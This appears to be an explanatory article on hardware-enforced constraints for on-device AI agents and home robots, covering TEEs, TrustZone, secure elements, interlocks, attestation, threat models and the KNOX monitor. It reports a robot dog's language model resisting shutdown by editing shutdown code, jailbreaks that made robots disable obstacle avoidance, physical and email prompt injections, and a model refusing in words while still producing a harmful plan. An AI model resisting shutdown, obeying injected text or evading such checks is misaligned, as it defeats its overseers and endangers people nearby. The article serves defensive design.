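# Hardware-enforced constraints on AI agents running on their own devices

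## How hardware can limit what an AI agent does

An on-device agent is an AI system that plans and acts from the device it runs on, such as a phone, computer, drone or robot. Hardware can limit such an agent by making certain actions depend on a component that the agent's software cannot alter, such as a protected part of the processor, a separate security chip, or a switch in a motor's power supply. A limit here is a rule about what the agent may do that must hold even if the agent acts against it. In a data centre, the operator can filter an agent's requests and shut it down, but often nobody can do this for an agent on a device that someone carries or keeps at home.

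*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, defines an agentic system as one built on a large language model that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human intervention between steps. The system plans in a loop, calls outside tools and keeps a lasting memory. Three imagined cases show why someone might limit such a system.

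A phone assistant reads its owner's messages and books and pays for travel, but the owner wants every large payment to require a fingerprint. An agent on a dedicated computer works overnight on code and correspondence, with access to a command line and stored passwords. Its owner wants a person to approve any software before the agent releases it under the company's signing key. A home robot tidies up with a powered arm, which must move slowly when someone is close. The robot is an embodied agent, meaning an on-device agent that moves a machine.

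### Why a rule in the prompt or in ordinary software may not hold

The easiest place to put any of these rules is the prompt, the text that the language model reads before it acts. A rule there influences the model but doesn't constrain it, because the model may misread the rule or ignore it to complete the task.

Attackers can also try to change what an agent does by placing text or images where it will read them, which is called prompt injection. The text can be in an email, a web page or a retrieved document, so the attacker needs no access to the device. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak sensitive data without any action by the user.

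A rule in program code is firmer. If the payment function compares each sum with a cap, no wording in an email can change that comparison. But the code is stored in a file that the operating system controls, so an agent that can run commands with administrator rights can edit the file or stop the program that enforces the rule. Forough and colleagues report that more than 75% of adversarial shell commands executed successfully in a test of agents running without isolation from the rest of the system.

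Moving the rule deeper into the operating system offers only limited protection. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, argues in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) that security at any layer depends on the layers beneath it, and concludes that protection should start in the silicon. An ordinary operating system does constrain an agent that has a restricted account and no way to gain higher privileges. But it is unclear whether anyone can show that no such way exists, given that the Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of code.

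### The three requirements of a reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and many of them wrote their own programs. Anderson (1972), reporting for a panel of specialists in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote that a hostile user "can simply modify an operating system to by-pass or suspend security controls". An AI agent with a command line is in much the same position as that user.

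The panel based its answer on the reference monitor, a component that every restricted action must pass through and that allows or blocks it. The monitor checks each attempt against a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is something they might act on, such as a file, program or device, and each cell lists the permitted operations. For the phone assistant, the cell in the assistant's row and the payment key's column might read "use only after the owner's fingerprint".

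Anderson set three requirements for any real mechanism of this kind:

- **It is always invoked.** If some programs can act without passing the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.
- **It is protected from change.** Anderson thought the reason obvious, since a check that the restricted party can alter gives no security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), also by Anderson, extends this to alteration by hand as well as by program.
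- **It is small enough to verify.** People must be able to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying it.

Anderson applied the requirements for a reference monitor to a commercial machine of the day, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it failed as a reference monitor because its check did not always apply. To read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the check suspended. The operating system did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and penetration teams had repeatedly broken into it, which showed that it could not protect itself.

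The same three requirements serve as tests for every mechanism described below. Anderson stated explicitly that they assume the system identifies its users correctly, guards or locks protect the equipment, communications are secure and the hardware works. Of these assumptions, physical protection suits a phone or a home robot worst, because whoever holds the device can open it.

### Trusted execution environments

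A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor whose code and memory the main operating system cannot read or change. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines it as an environment where unauthorised parties cannot view or alter data in use, or alter the code. When a TEE enforces a limit on an agent, preventing alteration usually matters more than secrecy. A spending cap, for example, can be public as long as unauthorised parties cannot change it, but any key used to enforce it must remain secret.

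Many TEEs keep their data apart by encrypting it. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French national cybersecurity agency, describes the process in three steps:

1. The processor reads data from the device's shared main memory and decrypts it with a key that belongs to the protected program alone.
2. The program works on the plain data inside the TEE, isolated from all other software.
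3. The processor encrypts the results again as they leave the TEE for main memory.

The hardware holds the key that encrypts the memory, and even software with the highest privileges cannot access it. An operating system that reads the memory directly gets only ciphertext.

A TEE protects the code and data inside it from the rest of the device, but it doesn't protect the device from that code. An agent inside a TEE can still send the payment, and a malicious email can still redirect it. In the single-agent design that Forough and colleagues sketch, one TEE holds the model, its memory, its credentials and the checks on its tool use. This design suits the threat they have in mind, an adversary who controls the underlying machine. It is weaker against the agent itself, because the checks are in the same TEE as the agent. To limit an agent, a designer would put the checks inside the TEE and the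 agent outside, or put them in separate TEEs.

### TrustZone and its two worlds

TrustZone is the TEE design from Arm, whose processor designs are used in most phones. Arm introduced it in 2004 and later adapted it to microcontrollers (Pinto and Santos, 2019, *Demystifying Arm TrustZone*). It splits the processor into a normal world, which runs the main operating system and its applications, and a secure world, which runs a small kernel and a few services such as key storage. Each processor core runs in only one world at a time.

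Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2021), the company's guide to TrustZone, sets out how one world hands over to the other:

1. An application in the normal world leaves a request in memory that both worlds can read. A driver in the operating system then executes a special instruction, the secure monitor call.
2. The instruction raises the processor to its highest privilege level, where a piece of firmware named the Secure Monitor takes over.
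3. The Secure Monitor saves the normal world's working state, loads that of the secure world and changes the bit that records which world is running.
4. The processor resumes in the secure world. The kernel there starts the service, which reads the request and acts on it or refuses. Control goes back the same way.

TrustZone controls access to memory with a signal that marks each request the processor sends across the chip as secure or non-secure. The chip's internal wiring blocks any non-secure request for a secure resource and raises a fault before the request arrives. A controller can divide the main memory into secure and non-secure regions, and only secure software can change the division.

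The same mechanism covers peripherals, so TrustZone could limit a robot's actions. A designer can assign the motor controller to the secure world alone. The main operating system then cannot address it directly, and every motor command has to go through a secure service. This largely meets the requirement that the check always apply.

Requests wait in normal-world memory, where malicious software can replace them, so Arm tells developers to treat everything that arrives from the normal world as possibly hostile. The secure service therefore cannot rely on a report from the robot's main system that nobody is near the arm.

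Another weakness is that the secure world typically runs only when the normal world's operating system schedules it, so whoever controls that operating system can keep it from running. Arm accepts this on the grounds that the attacker merely loses the secure services. That reasoning holds for a payment, which can't go through without the secure world's signature, but not for a robot arm already in motion, because a check that never runs can't stop it. Designers can give the secure world high-priority interrupts that the normal world cannot block, but they have to choose to do so. The Confidential Computing Consortium likewise considers attacks on availability outside the scope of what current hardware TEEs defend against.

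### Confidential virtual machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor manages the virtual machines that share a physical machine, and it can ordinarily read everything inside them. In a confidential virtual machine, the hardware prevents the hypervisor from doing this. The main implementations are Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA).

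CCA extends TrustZone's two worlds to four, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*. Confidential virtual machines run in a new Realm world, and the monitor that switches between worlds has a Root world to itself. Arm's introduction to CCA, *Learn the architecture* (2023), explains that the host software creates the virtual machine, gives it memory, schedules it and can destroy it, but cannot observe or modify what it executes. A compromised hypervisor can still keep the virtual machine from running, so CCA shares TrustZone's weakness over timing.

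In practice, TrustZone and CCA differ in who can use the protected space. TrustZone offers a single secure world with fixed boundaries, which typically belongs to the platform vendor, according to the Arm software group Linaro. A company that wants to put its own limit there usually needs the device maker's cooperation. CCA lets ordinary developers create protected machines on demand.

A confidential virtual machine usually contains a whole operating system, which makes it hard to meet the requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify. Intel's older SGX design protects only a selected part of one program. ANSSI notes that some people prefer SGX because this leaves less code to review, although developers have to restructure their applications and researchers have reported vulnerabilities in it for years.

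ANSSI reports that manufacturers have in recent years restricted their confidential computing features to servers, which narrows the choice further. The dedicated computer might have these features if its builder chose a server processor. The phone and the home robot more likely have TrustZone.

### Secure elements

A secure element is a separate chip, or a separate processor on the main chip, that holds keys and performs a few fixed operations with them. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes one built into the main chip, with its own processor, start-up code and encrypted memory. Apple designed it to keep user data safe even if an attacker takes over the core of the main operating system. Software can ask it to encrypt or decrypt data with its hardware keys but cannot extract the keys.

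StrongBox, Google's equivalent for Android phones, requires a processor that shares no cache or memory with the main one. Android's *Keys and Credentials*, part of the rules for device makers, allows the main processor to block access to StrongBox but not to alter StrongBox's processing.

A key can limit an agent when some action is impossible without it. Suppose a bank accepts only payments signed with a key in the phone's secure element, and the secure element signs only after a fingerprint check. The phone assistant can then prepare a payment but cannot complete it without the user's fingerprint. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) explains how the fingerprint check resists a compromised operating system. The phone's trusted execution environment (TEE) verifies the fingerprint and issues a token, which the secure element checks using a secret that only it and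 the TEE hold. The main operating system can therefore pass the token along but cannot forge one. Google cites the spread of autonomous software agents as one reason for such designs, because users need assurance that software cannot silently act for them.

A secure element protects its keys, but cannot by itself guarantee that the data it receives for signing is correct. The Confidential Computing Consortium makes this point about the trusted platform module, a similar chip in many computers. If the screen shows one sum and the chip receives another, a genuine fingerprint still approves the wrong payment.

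### Secure boot and attestation

All of these protections depend on the right software being in place. With secure boot, a device that is starting up checks each piece of software for a valid signature before running it. The process begins with code in the chip's read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite and everyone has to trust.

A device can still start after a signature check fails. Arm describes a phone that skips a TEE with an invalid signature and starts the main operating system anyway. That may be sensible for a phone, which loses only some services. In a robot that relies on the TEE to limit the agent, it would remove the limit unless the motors cannot run without the TEE.

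Attestation is a report of which software a device has loaded, signed with a key held in hardware. The recipient checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the reported software with what it expects. Attestation becomes a limit only when a remote party, such as a bank, withholds a key or a service until the report passes these checks. ANSSI leaves TrustZone out of its analysis because TrustZone does not provide remote attestation of the code it runs. Android phones do offer a narrower kind, in which secure hardware certifies that it created and holds a particular key.

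### Interlocks

An interlock is a mechanism outside the agent's computer that prevents or stops an action when a set condition holds. In a microwave oven, for example, opening the door trips a switch that cuts power to the heating, whatever program the oven is running. On the home robot, a pressure-sensitive bumper could trigger safe torque off, a function of the motor's drive that removes the power the motor needs to produce torque.

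A simple interlock largely meets Anderson's requirements. The check always applies if the motor's power has to pass through the interlock. The agent cannot reprogram an interlock that has no data connection, although it may be able to reach the device with the robot's arm. A switch and a relay are also small enough for an engineer to analyse completely, unlike almost all software.

The drawback of hardware limits is that they are coarse. A bumper switch responds to force, whether the robot hits a person or a sofa. Cutting the power is not safe for every machine, since a drone without power falls. An interlock also needs something physical to interrupt, so it can hold back a robot's arm but cannot separate a phone assistant's permitted payments from forbidden ones.

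## Deciding whom the limit must hold against

A person who can open the device may be able to disable a limit that the agent cannot switch off. A designer therefore has to decide whom the limit must hold against before choosing any hardware. Security engineers record this decision in a threat model, which lists the opponents, the access each one has, and the components the designer trusts.

A limit on an on-device agent may have to hold against five opponents: the agent itself acting through code, an outsider who steers it by prompt injection, the owner, a thief or laboratory with the device in hand, and the maker or whoever else signs its updates. They differ mainly in access. For example, a thief has the hardware but no passwords, while the maker can change every unit remotely.

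### A home robot with two limits

From here on, the example will be the home robot, which now also orders household supplies. It may move no faster than 0.5 m/s near people, about a third of walking pace, and spend no more than $50 on a purchase.

Suppose a small motion controller, separate from the agent's computer and with its own sensor for detecting people, caps the speed of the motors. For purchases, a check in the main processor's secure world compares each amount with the $50 limit before a secure element signs the payment.

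The speed limit protects everyone in the house, including visitors and children, so it has to hold against the owner, who may find it a nuisance. The purchase limit protects the owner, who is free to raise it.

| Opponent | Access | What must hold for the speed limit | What must hold for the purchase limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, through code | Anything the main computer can do, perhaps with full control of its operating system | The motion controller, which the main computer must not be able to reprogram | The secure world and the key in the secure element |
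| An outsider, by prompt injection | Text or images where the robot will read them | The same controller, relying on its own sensor | The same check, applied to the sum that the secure element signs |
| The owner | Passwords, settings and the robot itself, for years | The controller's approved software and its housing | Nothing, because the owner sets this limit |
| A thief or laboratory | The robot in hand, with tools | The controller's housing, if this opponent matters at all | The tamper resistance of the secure element and the secure world |
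| The maker or update signer | Signed software for every robot, and perhaps remote control | A speed cap in a circuit that no update can change | Nothing on the robot, so the bank needs a cap of its own |

### The conditions attached to a maker's promise

A maker's security promise applies only if the opponent has no more than a stated kind of access and the trusted parts work correctly. AMD (2020) laid out such conditions in detail in its white paper on SEV-SNP, the confidential virtual machine design in its server processors. Of the devices considered so far, only the dedicated computer is likely to contain SEV-SNP, but the paper shows how narrow a promise can be.

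AMD fully trusts its own chip, the security processor inside that chip, and the protected virtual machine. It assumes that everything else, including the start-up firmware, the hypervisor and the device drivers, is malicious and may act together. Under these assumptions, the design is meant to stop other software from reading the protected memory and to ensure that the virtual machine either reads back the value it last wrote or gets an error. AMD describes these protections as goals and does not guarantee that its products fully achieve them.

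As with any TEE, the promise doesn't protect against an agent running inside. The terms on availability are more useful, because the hypervisor can always take back control or terminate a virtual machine, and the virtual machine can't prevent this. Whoever controls the hypervisor can therefore stop an agent inside a confidential virtual machine. But if the agent controls the hypervisor and the check runs in the virtual machine, the agent can stop the check.

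### The agent and the outsiders who steer it

A careful designer assumes that the agent fully controls the main operating system. TEEs and secure elements are best suited to this threat because their makers designed them to protect against a hostile operating system.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes an agent working against a control on a physical machine. A language model patrolled a room through a robot dog, using its camera and movement commands. Pressing a big red button in the room would shut the robot down on its next action. When the model saw someone press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by modifying the code that handled it. It resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did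 not eliminate it in the simulated trials.

Ten physical trials are too few to give a reliable rate, and researchers disagree about the motive. Palisade had earlier reported similar behaviour in tests without a robot. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explained those results better than self-preservation did, according to a replication project on the blog of BlueDot, a training organisation. The motive hardly matters for designing a limit. The button depended on code that the model could edit, and a button wired into the motors' power supply would have stopped the dog whatever the model was trying to do.

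An outsider can try to steer a robot by placing text on a wall or a kitchen counter. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 70% to 98% in simulated environments for attackers who had no contact with the device and no knowledge of the model's inner workings.

Success rates may be lower in a real house. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) inserted its text directly into what the model received from its surroundings, and it calls its success rates an upper bound because a real text-recognition system would misread some signs. Simple defences also help. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon and Muthugala, 2026) tried 20 attack texts on a system that plans how a robot sorts objects. A defensive prompt, a second verification stage and the masking of text in the image all reduced the risk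 substantially. Such defences may get in the way when a robot has to read labels, for example to put away groceries or medicine.

An outsider who succeeds can do only what the agent can do. A limit that holds against an agent with full control of the operating system therefore holds against the outsider too, as long as the check doesn't rely on anything the agent reports. This is why the motion controller has its own sensor for people. The limit doesn't prevent harm that stays within it, though, so an outsider could still get the robot to spend $49 on something nobody in the house wants.

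### The owner

An owner who wants to remove the robot's speed limit has the passwords, the settings, the robot itself and years to work on it. Many protections in consumer devices would not stop such a person, because they exist to serve the owner. For instance, the fingerprint check on a phone's payment key is designed to let the owner through.

If the limit is only a learned behavior of the model, the owner may be able to bypass it without tools. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* describes tests on a range of AI-controlled robots, including a commercial robot dog. The robots easily rejected openly malicious commands, but the testers got them to do hazardous things with text prompts alone. This worked because the refusals came from a language model. The home robot's motion controller doesn't process language, so the owner can't use a prompt to make it allow a higher speed.

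Some limits do not need to hold against the owner. Owners of NEO, a home robot from 1X, can keep it out of parts of their home, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Presumably they can also let it back in, so that limit only has to bind the robot. 1X's chief executive also says that NEO can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things. If the restriction on hot things is a safety rule and not just a physical weakness of the hand, it also has to hold against an owner who wants NEO to handle hot things while cooking.

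Secure boot can stop an owner from installing other software if the maker offers no setting that turns off the signature check. An owner can also keep the robot offline, so a limit that depends on a distant server should leave the robot slow when it cannot reach that server. An owner who opens the case has the same physical access as a thief, with more time and no need to hide.

### A thief or laboratory with the device in hand

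Makers often exclude this opponent from their promises. AMD's white paper covers one kind of physical attack, offline analysis of the memory chips, but leaves out attacks on a running machine's memory bus, which connects the processor to memory. In 2020, AMD described these attacks as very complex and requiring considerable local access and resources.

In October 2025, researchers published an attack of this kind, TEE.fail, which exposed encrypted data in use on servers with current DDR5 memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms the result and says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on another attack, which required privileged software access and physical access to the motherboard. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025)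 also keeps to the company's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope.

The security writer Bruce Schneier rejects this defence. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), he argues that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". AMD's own white paper lends the objection some weight. It cites customers' wish to protect their work from the cloud administrator as a reason for the technology, and a cloud company can open its own machines. The exclusion matters even more for a robot in a living room, which has no guards or locked server room to protect it.

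Research designs for limiting agents and robots usually defend against hostile software but not physical attacks. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) checks an agent's actions inside a confidential virtual machine and treats the host's operating system as untrusted, but excludes attacks that rely on physical access. *Ringmaster* (Habeeb and Chen, 2026) keeps a drone's flight controller running when the main operating system is hostile, but assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the chip. These results are good evidence about hostile software, but not about attackers with physical access, such as someone who has taken the drone home.

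A maker that excludes physical attacks has not committed to stopping them and may not fix a weakness when someone finds one, though some attacks may still fail. A designer who needs protection against physical attackers has to find a component whose maker does commit to stopping them.

The home robot's two limits differ in how much they need to hold against a thief. A thief probably wants the payment key and has little interest in how fast the arm moves. The owner can also ask the bank to cancel the key once the robot is missing, which may protect the money better than any chip.

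### The maker and whoever signs the updates

Secure boot accepts any software that carries the right signature, so the maker can remotely replace the limit-enforcing software on every robot at once. A criminal who steals the signing key or a government that compels its use can do the same, and a careless engineer could remove the limit by accident. Attestation can reveal the change, but only to someone who checks the reports.

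Some makers can also operate their robots remotely. Owners of NEO can schedule chore sessions in which a 1X employee controls the robot from the company's headquarters in California, seeing and hearing through it, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. A check on the agent's plans would miss these movements because a person directs them, but a speed cap between the computer and the motors would still apply.

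A limit can hold against the maker only if updates cannot change the part that enforces it. On the home robot, this part could be a fixed circuit that caps motor speed when its sensor detects a person. The maker designed that circuit too, so some trust in the maker is still needed, but an independent laboratory can examine it once and know that no later update will alter it. If the maker can update the secure world, nothing on the robot can enforce the purchase limit against the maker, so the bank would have to refuse payments above $50.

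### When the agent has hands

Threat models usually separate attackers who run software from attackers who have physical access to the hardware. An embodied agent could be both, if it has an arm that can reach its own casing or another device. A security guarantee that excludes physical access would then not cover some of what the agent itself can do.

Robots can already do some of the physical work involved. *A Modular Dual-Arm Robotic Cell for Disassembly and Repair* (Ruhe, Harlacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed station for repairing industrial controllers, motor drives and operator panels that weren't designed for robots to service. It has removed screws, opened covers and released snap-fit housings. People gave it models of each device and the order of the steps, and had to recalibrate its force settings on the real hardware. The team is still measuring how often the operations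 succeed.

Meta is testing robots that swap network cables, reseat components and restart servers in its data centres, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED. The cabling robots work under supervision and more slowly than human technicians, and Meta has acknowledged internally that robots cannot yet handle the dense cabling of some Nvidia systems. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) likewise describes cable routing and connector insertion in industry as still largely manual.

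Machines have also helped people examine the security of electronics. *Ice Ice Baby* (Cui, 2023) presents a purpose-built machine that automates the extraction of memory contents from embedded devices. In 2026 the hardware researcher Jon Gaines released software that lets an AI agent direct a probing machine over a circuit board, for authorised laboratory work. Both are specialised tools that people designed and set up for the task, not household robots acting on their own initiative.

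Apparently nobody has publicly shown an agent tampering with hardware on its own initiative to remove a limit. Palisade's report describes a robot dog whose model changed code but did not interfere with the hardware. This is only modestly reassuring, because robots are becoming more dexterous and some tampering requires very little dexterity. Pressing a switch is far easier than working on a circuit board, and Meta already has a simple device that presses a computer's power button.

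A designer can deal with much of this at the design stage by working out what the arm can reach. On the home robot, the motion controller, its sensor and the wiring between them should be out of the arm's reach, and the motors should lose power if any of that wiring comes loose. A second robot in the house may reach places the first cannot, so the designer should check its reach too. A household arm is much easier to keep out than someone with laboratory equipment, and an ordinary closed housing may be enough for now.

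## Writing a rule that hardware can apply

Each of the home robot's limits can be checked by comparing a number with a threshold, 0.5 m/s for its speed and $50 for a price. Its owner would probably also like a rule such as "do not help anyone cause harm". No sensor measures harm, so something has to judge what an action means before any check can apply that rule.

Protected hardware can stop an agent from changing a rule, but it can't supply a good one. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for authorising high-risk AI actions, makes the same point about reference monitors, which enforce a policy without determining what it should be.

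### Measurable rules and rules about meaning

A measurable rule either limits something a device can sense or count, such as speed, force, position, or money spent, or lists what is permitted, such as the tools an agent may use or the system calls it may make. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file. A rule about meaning depends on what an action means in context.

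Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, similarly distinguish physical safety from semantic safety. Physical safety means staying out of a defined set of physical states, such as collisions, and engineers have spent decades developing methods that give strong assurances about it. Semantic safety covers common-sense constraints, such as not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and not leaving a blanket on a space heater. Sinha and colleagues think listing them all is infeasible. Fazl Barez, who wrote the Oxford Martin School article on manipulated robots, gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the movement is the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

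Sinha and colleagues point out that the two kinds of safety lie on a spectrum, and the robot's speed limit is an example. To slow down "near people", the motion controller has to recognise a person, and it may not recognise a child under a blanket. A designer could remove most of that judgement by capping the speed whenever anything comes within two metres, but the robot would then also slow down for chairs.

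The speed comparison itself fits in a small circuit or a few lines of code. People can test it thoroughly, and the hardware keeps the agent from altering it. For the rule about harm, the designer could put a language model inside a TEE and have it judge every action. The hardware would then ensure that this model made each decision, but not that the decisions were right. A model that misses one harmful request in five will still miss one in five inside a TEE. A language model also fails Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify.

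Monitors also have theoretical limits. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) summarises a result by the computer scientist Fred Schneider about monitors that see only what a program has done so far and can only allow the next action or stop the program. Such a monitor can enforce exactly the rules known as safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. For example, it can keep the robot below a certain speed but can't make it bring someone their medicine.

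A monitor also has to work from what the agent does, because it can't observe what the agent intends. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitored agent keeps to its contract whatever its language model proposes, provided that the monitor intercepts every effect and identifies it correctly. What the model says is a poor substitute for observing those effects. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which a robot's model verbally refused a command but still produced the plan to carry it out.

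Even a measurable rule can fail to achieve its purpose. Ten $49 purchases each satisfy the $50 limit but total $490. A monitor that records past purchases can also enforce a weekly limit, as long as the agent can't reset the count.

### How KNOX combines exact checks with a judge

KNOX, which Duddu and colleagues published in October 2026, applies both kinds of rule to the same agent. They built it for regulators. The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, where authorities can watch an AI system in a controlled environment before it goes on the market.

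The agent has a planner and an executor, each a language model. A task runs as follows:

1. The planner reads the user's request, before any outside content can influence it, and writes an ordered list of the tool calls the task should need.
2. KNOX turns this plan into an **attested policy manifest**. The manifest contains the expected calls, the system calls and file locations those tools need, the laws that apply, and the conditions for stopping. In one example, the agent may summarise a file and email an auditor, within eight turns and without writing any file above 64 MB. A signed record ties the manifest to the original request.
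3. The executor proposes tool calls one at a time, and an **attested reference monitor** checks each one. The monitor computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the proposed call and compares it with the hash of the call expected at that point. A different tool, a changed parameter or the wrong order produces a mismatch, and the monitor blocks the call.
4. The monitor records every allowed or blocked action in an **attested execution graph**. Each entry's hash incorporates the previous one, and the hardware signs the result, so a regulator can detect a missing, altered or reordered entry.

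Checking legal compliance takes more than a match of this kind. KNOX describes each disclosure of data by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and grounds for sending. It then uses a language model to judge whether the disclosure is lawful under the EU's data protection law, GDPR, or the US health privacy law, HIPAA. For example, when a hospital's agent sends lab results for payment, the answer can change if the recipient is a marketing company instead of an insurer, even if the other four facts stay the same.

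Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on a server with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics processor with its own TEE. The agents used simulated versions of 40 services, such as Gmail and Slack, which returned placeholder responses. The 13 workloads ranged from one agent with one task to six agents with six tasks, and three models served as executor.

| What KNOX checks | How it decides | Violations blocked | Permitted actions allowed |
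|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Exact match with the plan | 100% | 100% |
| System calls | Comparison with a permitted list | 100% | 100% |
| Stop conditions | Fixed test of time, resources or a stop signal | 100% | 100% |
| Legal compliance | A language model's judgement | 82% to 100%, depending on the executor | 90% to 96% |

The score for system calls needs a qualification, because a tool can make these calls from inside its own code, where the monitor can't detect them. In a set of 100 cases that included such calls, the monitor alone stopped 74%, and filters in the operating system's kernel stopped the rest. The hardware's report doesn't directly prove that those filters were in place, and Duddu and colleagues leave this gap for future work.

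The checks and attestations added less than 1% to the agents' running time on tasks that lasted seconds or minutes. That figure excludes the overhead of running the models inside TEEs, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks. A single hardware attestation took about 4 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to respond but could matter in a motor controller.

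The perfect scores mainly confirm that the monitor works as designed, since two tool calls are either identical or not. The hard part is now writing the plan, which a language model does. Duddu and colleagues assume an attacker who can manipulate only outside content. If the user asks for something harmful and the planner complies, the monitor will enforce a harmful plan.

For the legal check, the hardware can prove which model gave the answer and what information it had. Duddu and colleagues say they can only measure the judge's accuracy, not prove it. With one executor, about 18% of the unlawful disclosures got through. A regulator collecting evidence about an agent may accept that, but a patient relying on the check to keep lab results private would not.

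Exact matching also suits office work better than housework. A robot can't list its exact movements before tidying a room, and the price of detergent may change between planning and purchase. The robot's rules have to be ranges, such as "at most $50", which hardware can still check with certainty using a fixed comparison.

KNOX is a server prototype. A phone or home robot probably couldn't run it as it stands, because it needs a confidential virtual machine and a graphics processor with equivalent protection. Duddu and colleagues expect it to also work on AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA.

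### What text prompts have made robots do

How much a robot needs a rule about harm depends on what people can prompt it to do. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tested an NVIDIA language model for self-driving, a wheeled Jackal robot with a GPT-4o planner, and the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog. They chose seven hazardous acts for each system and tried five times to elicit each act with every method.

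When the researchers asked outright, the systems complied in 9 of 105 attempts. An automated jailbreaking method, which words requests to get past a model's refusals, then succeeded in all 105. The self-driving model was not driving a car, so success meant only that it produced a dangerous plan. The robot dog physically carried out the commands. Its obstacle avoidance was a function that the language model could call, and the researchers got the model to turn it off.

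Those models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave three of OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models control of a robot arm through Codex, the company's coding agent. The 36 tasks included innocent requests that the scene made dangerous, openly malicious requests, and prompt injections in emails or in the robot's own software. Between 72% and 94% of attempts in simulation ended in an unsafe outcome, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did.

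No model declined a task or asked for confirmation in any recorded run, so the lower rates reflect failed attempts rather than caution. GPT-6 Astra did the most harm at its highest reasoning effort. The sample is small, with only 11 prompt-injection tasks, so one task changes the prompt-injection rate by nine percentage points. The "unsafe" label also covers outcomes ranging from fire hazards to rude words on a whiteboard.

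One of these tasks shows how a measurable rule can fail. The agent could edit the configuration file that held the arm's joint limits and speed caps. An email with false information led the agent to cut one joint's permitted rotation from 320 degrees to 40, which made the arm less useful. The agent could use the same access to loosen the limit.

### Which acts a speed or force cap would have stopped

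The Jackal and the robot dog were tested on the same seven acts. A cap on speed or force would have helped with at most two of them.

| Act | Effect of a speed or force cap | Another rule that might work |
|---|---|---|
| Colliding with a person | A softer impact | Stop when anything comes close |
| Knocking shelves onto a person | Prevention, if toppling them takes more force than the cap allows | Keep away from the shelves |
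| Entering a forbidden area | None | A boundary that the robot cannot cross |
| Blocking an emergency exit | None, since a parked robot breaks no speed limit | A no-parking zone at the exit |
| Secretly watching people | None | A camera switch that the agent cannot operate |
| Looking for objects to use as weapons | None | A judgement of purpose |
| Finding the most harmful place for a bomb | None | A judgement of purpose |

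Zones would cover several acts that a speed cap misses, if someone has marked the zones in advance and the check doesn't rely on the agent's own report of its location. The last two acts are harder to cover because their movements look like those of an ordinary search or delivery.

A speed cap would likewise have helped with only some of the self-driving model's seven acts. It would have softened collisions with a bus, a barrier or pedestrians, but it would not have stopped the car from driving off a bridge, entering a construction zone or running a red light. Limits on speed and force would also fail to prevent the harm in many of Sun and Zhang's tasks. For example, wiping a power strip with a wet cloth is dangerous even if a robot arm does it slowly and gently.

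Barez recommends zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, along with a physical emergency brake. A wide enough zone could even prevent the kettle accident, but the robot could then never hand anyone a cup. Designers often face this choice. A measurable rule can stand in for a rule about meaning, but it also forbids some harmless and useful actions. For example, a cooker that only a person can switch on would stop the robot from heating an empty pot, but it would also stop the robot from making dinner unattended.

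### Gates that judge a command before the robot acts

Several research teams have tried to supply the missing judgement with a gate that checks a command or plan before the robot carries it out. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes one called RoboGuard. A language model that has no access to the user's prompt turns general safety rules and the robot's map of its surroundings into logical formulas, such as one that forbids going to the spot where a person is standing. An ordinary program then checks the plan against these formulas.

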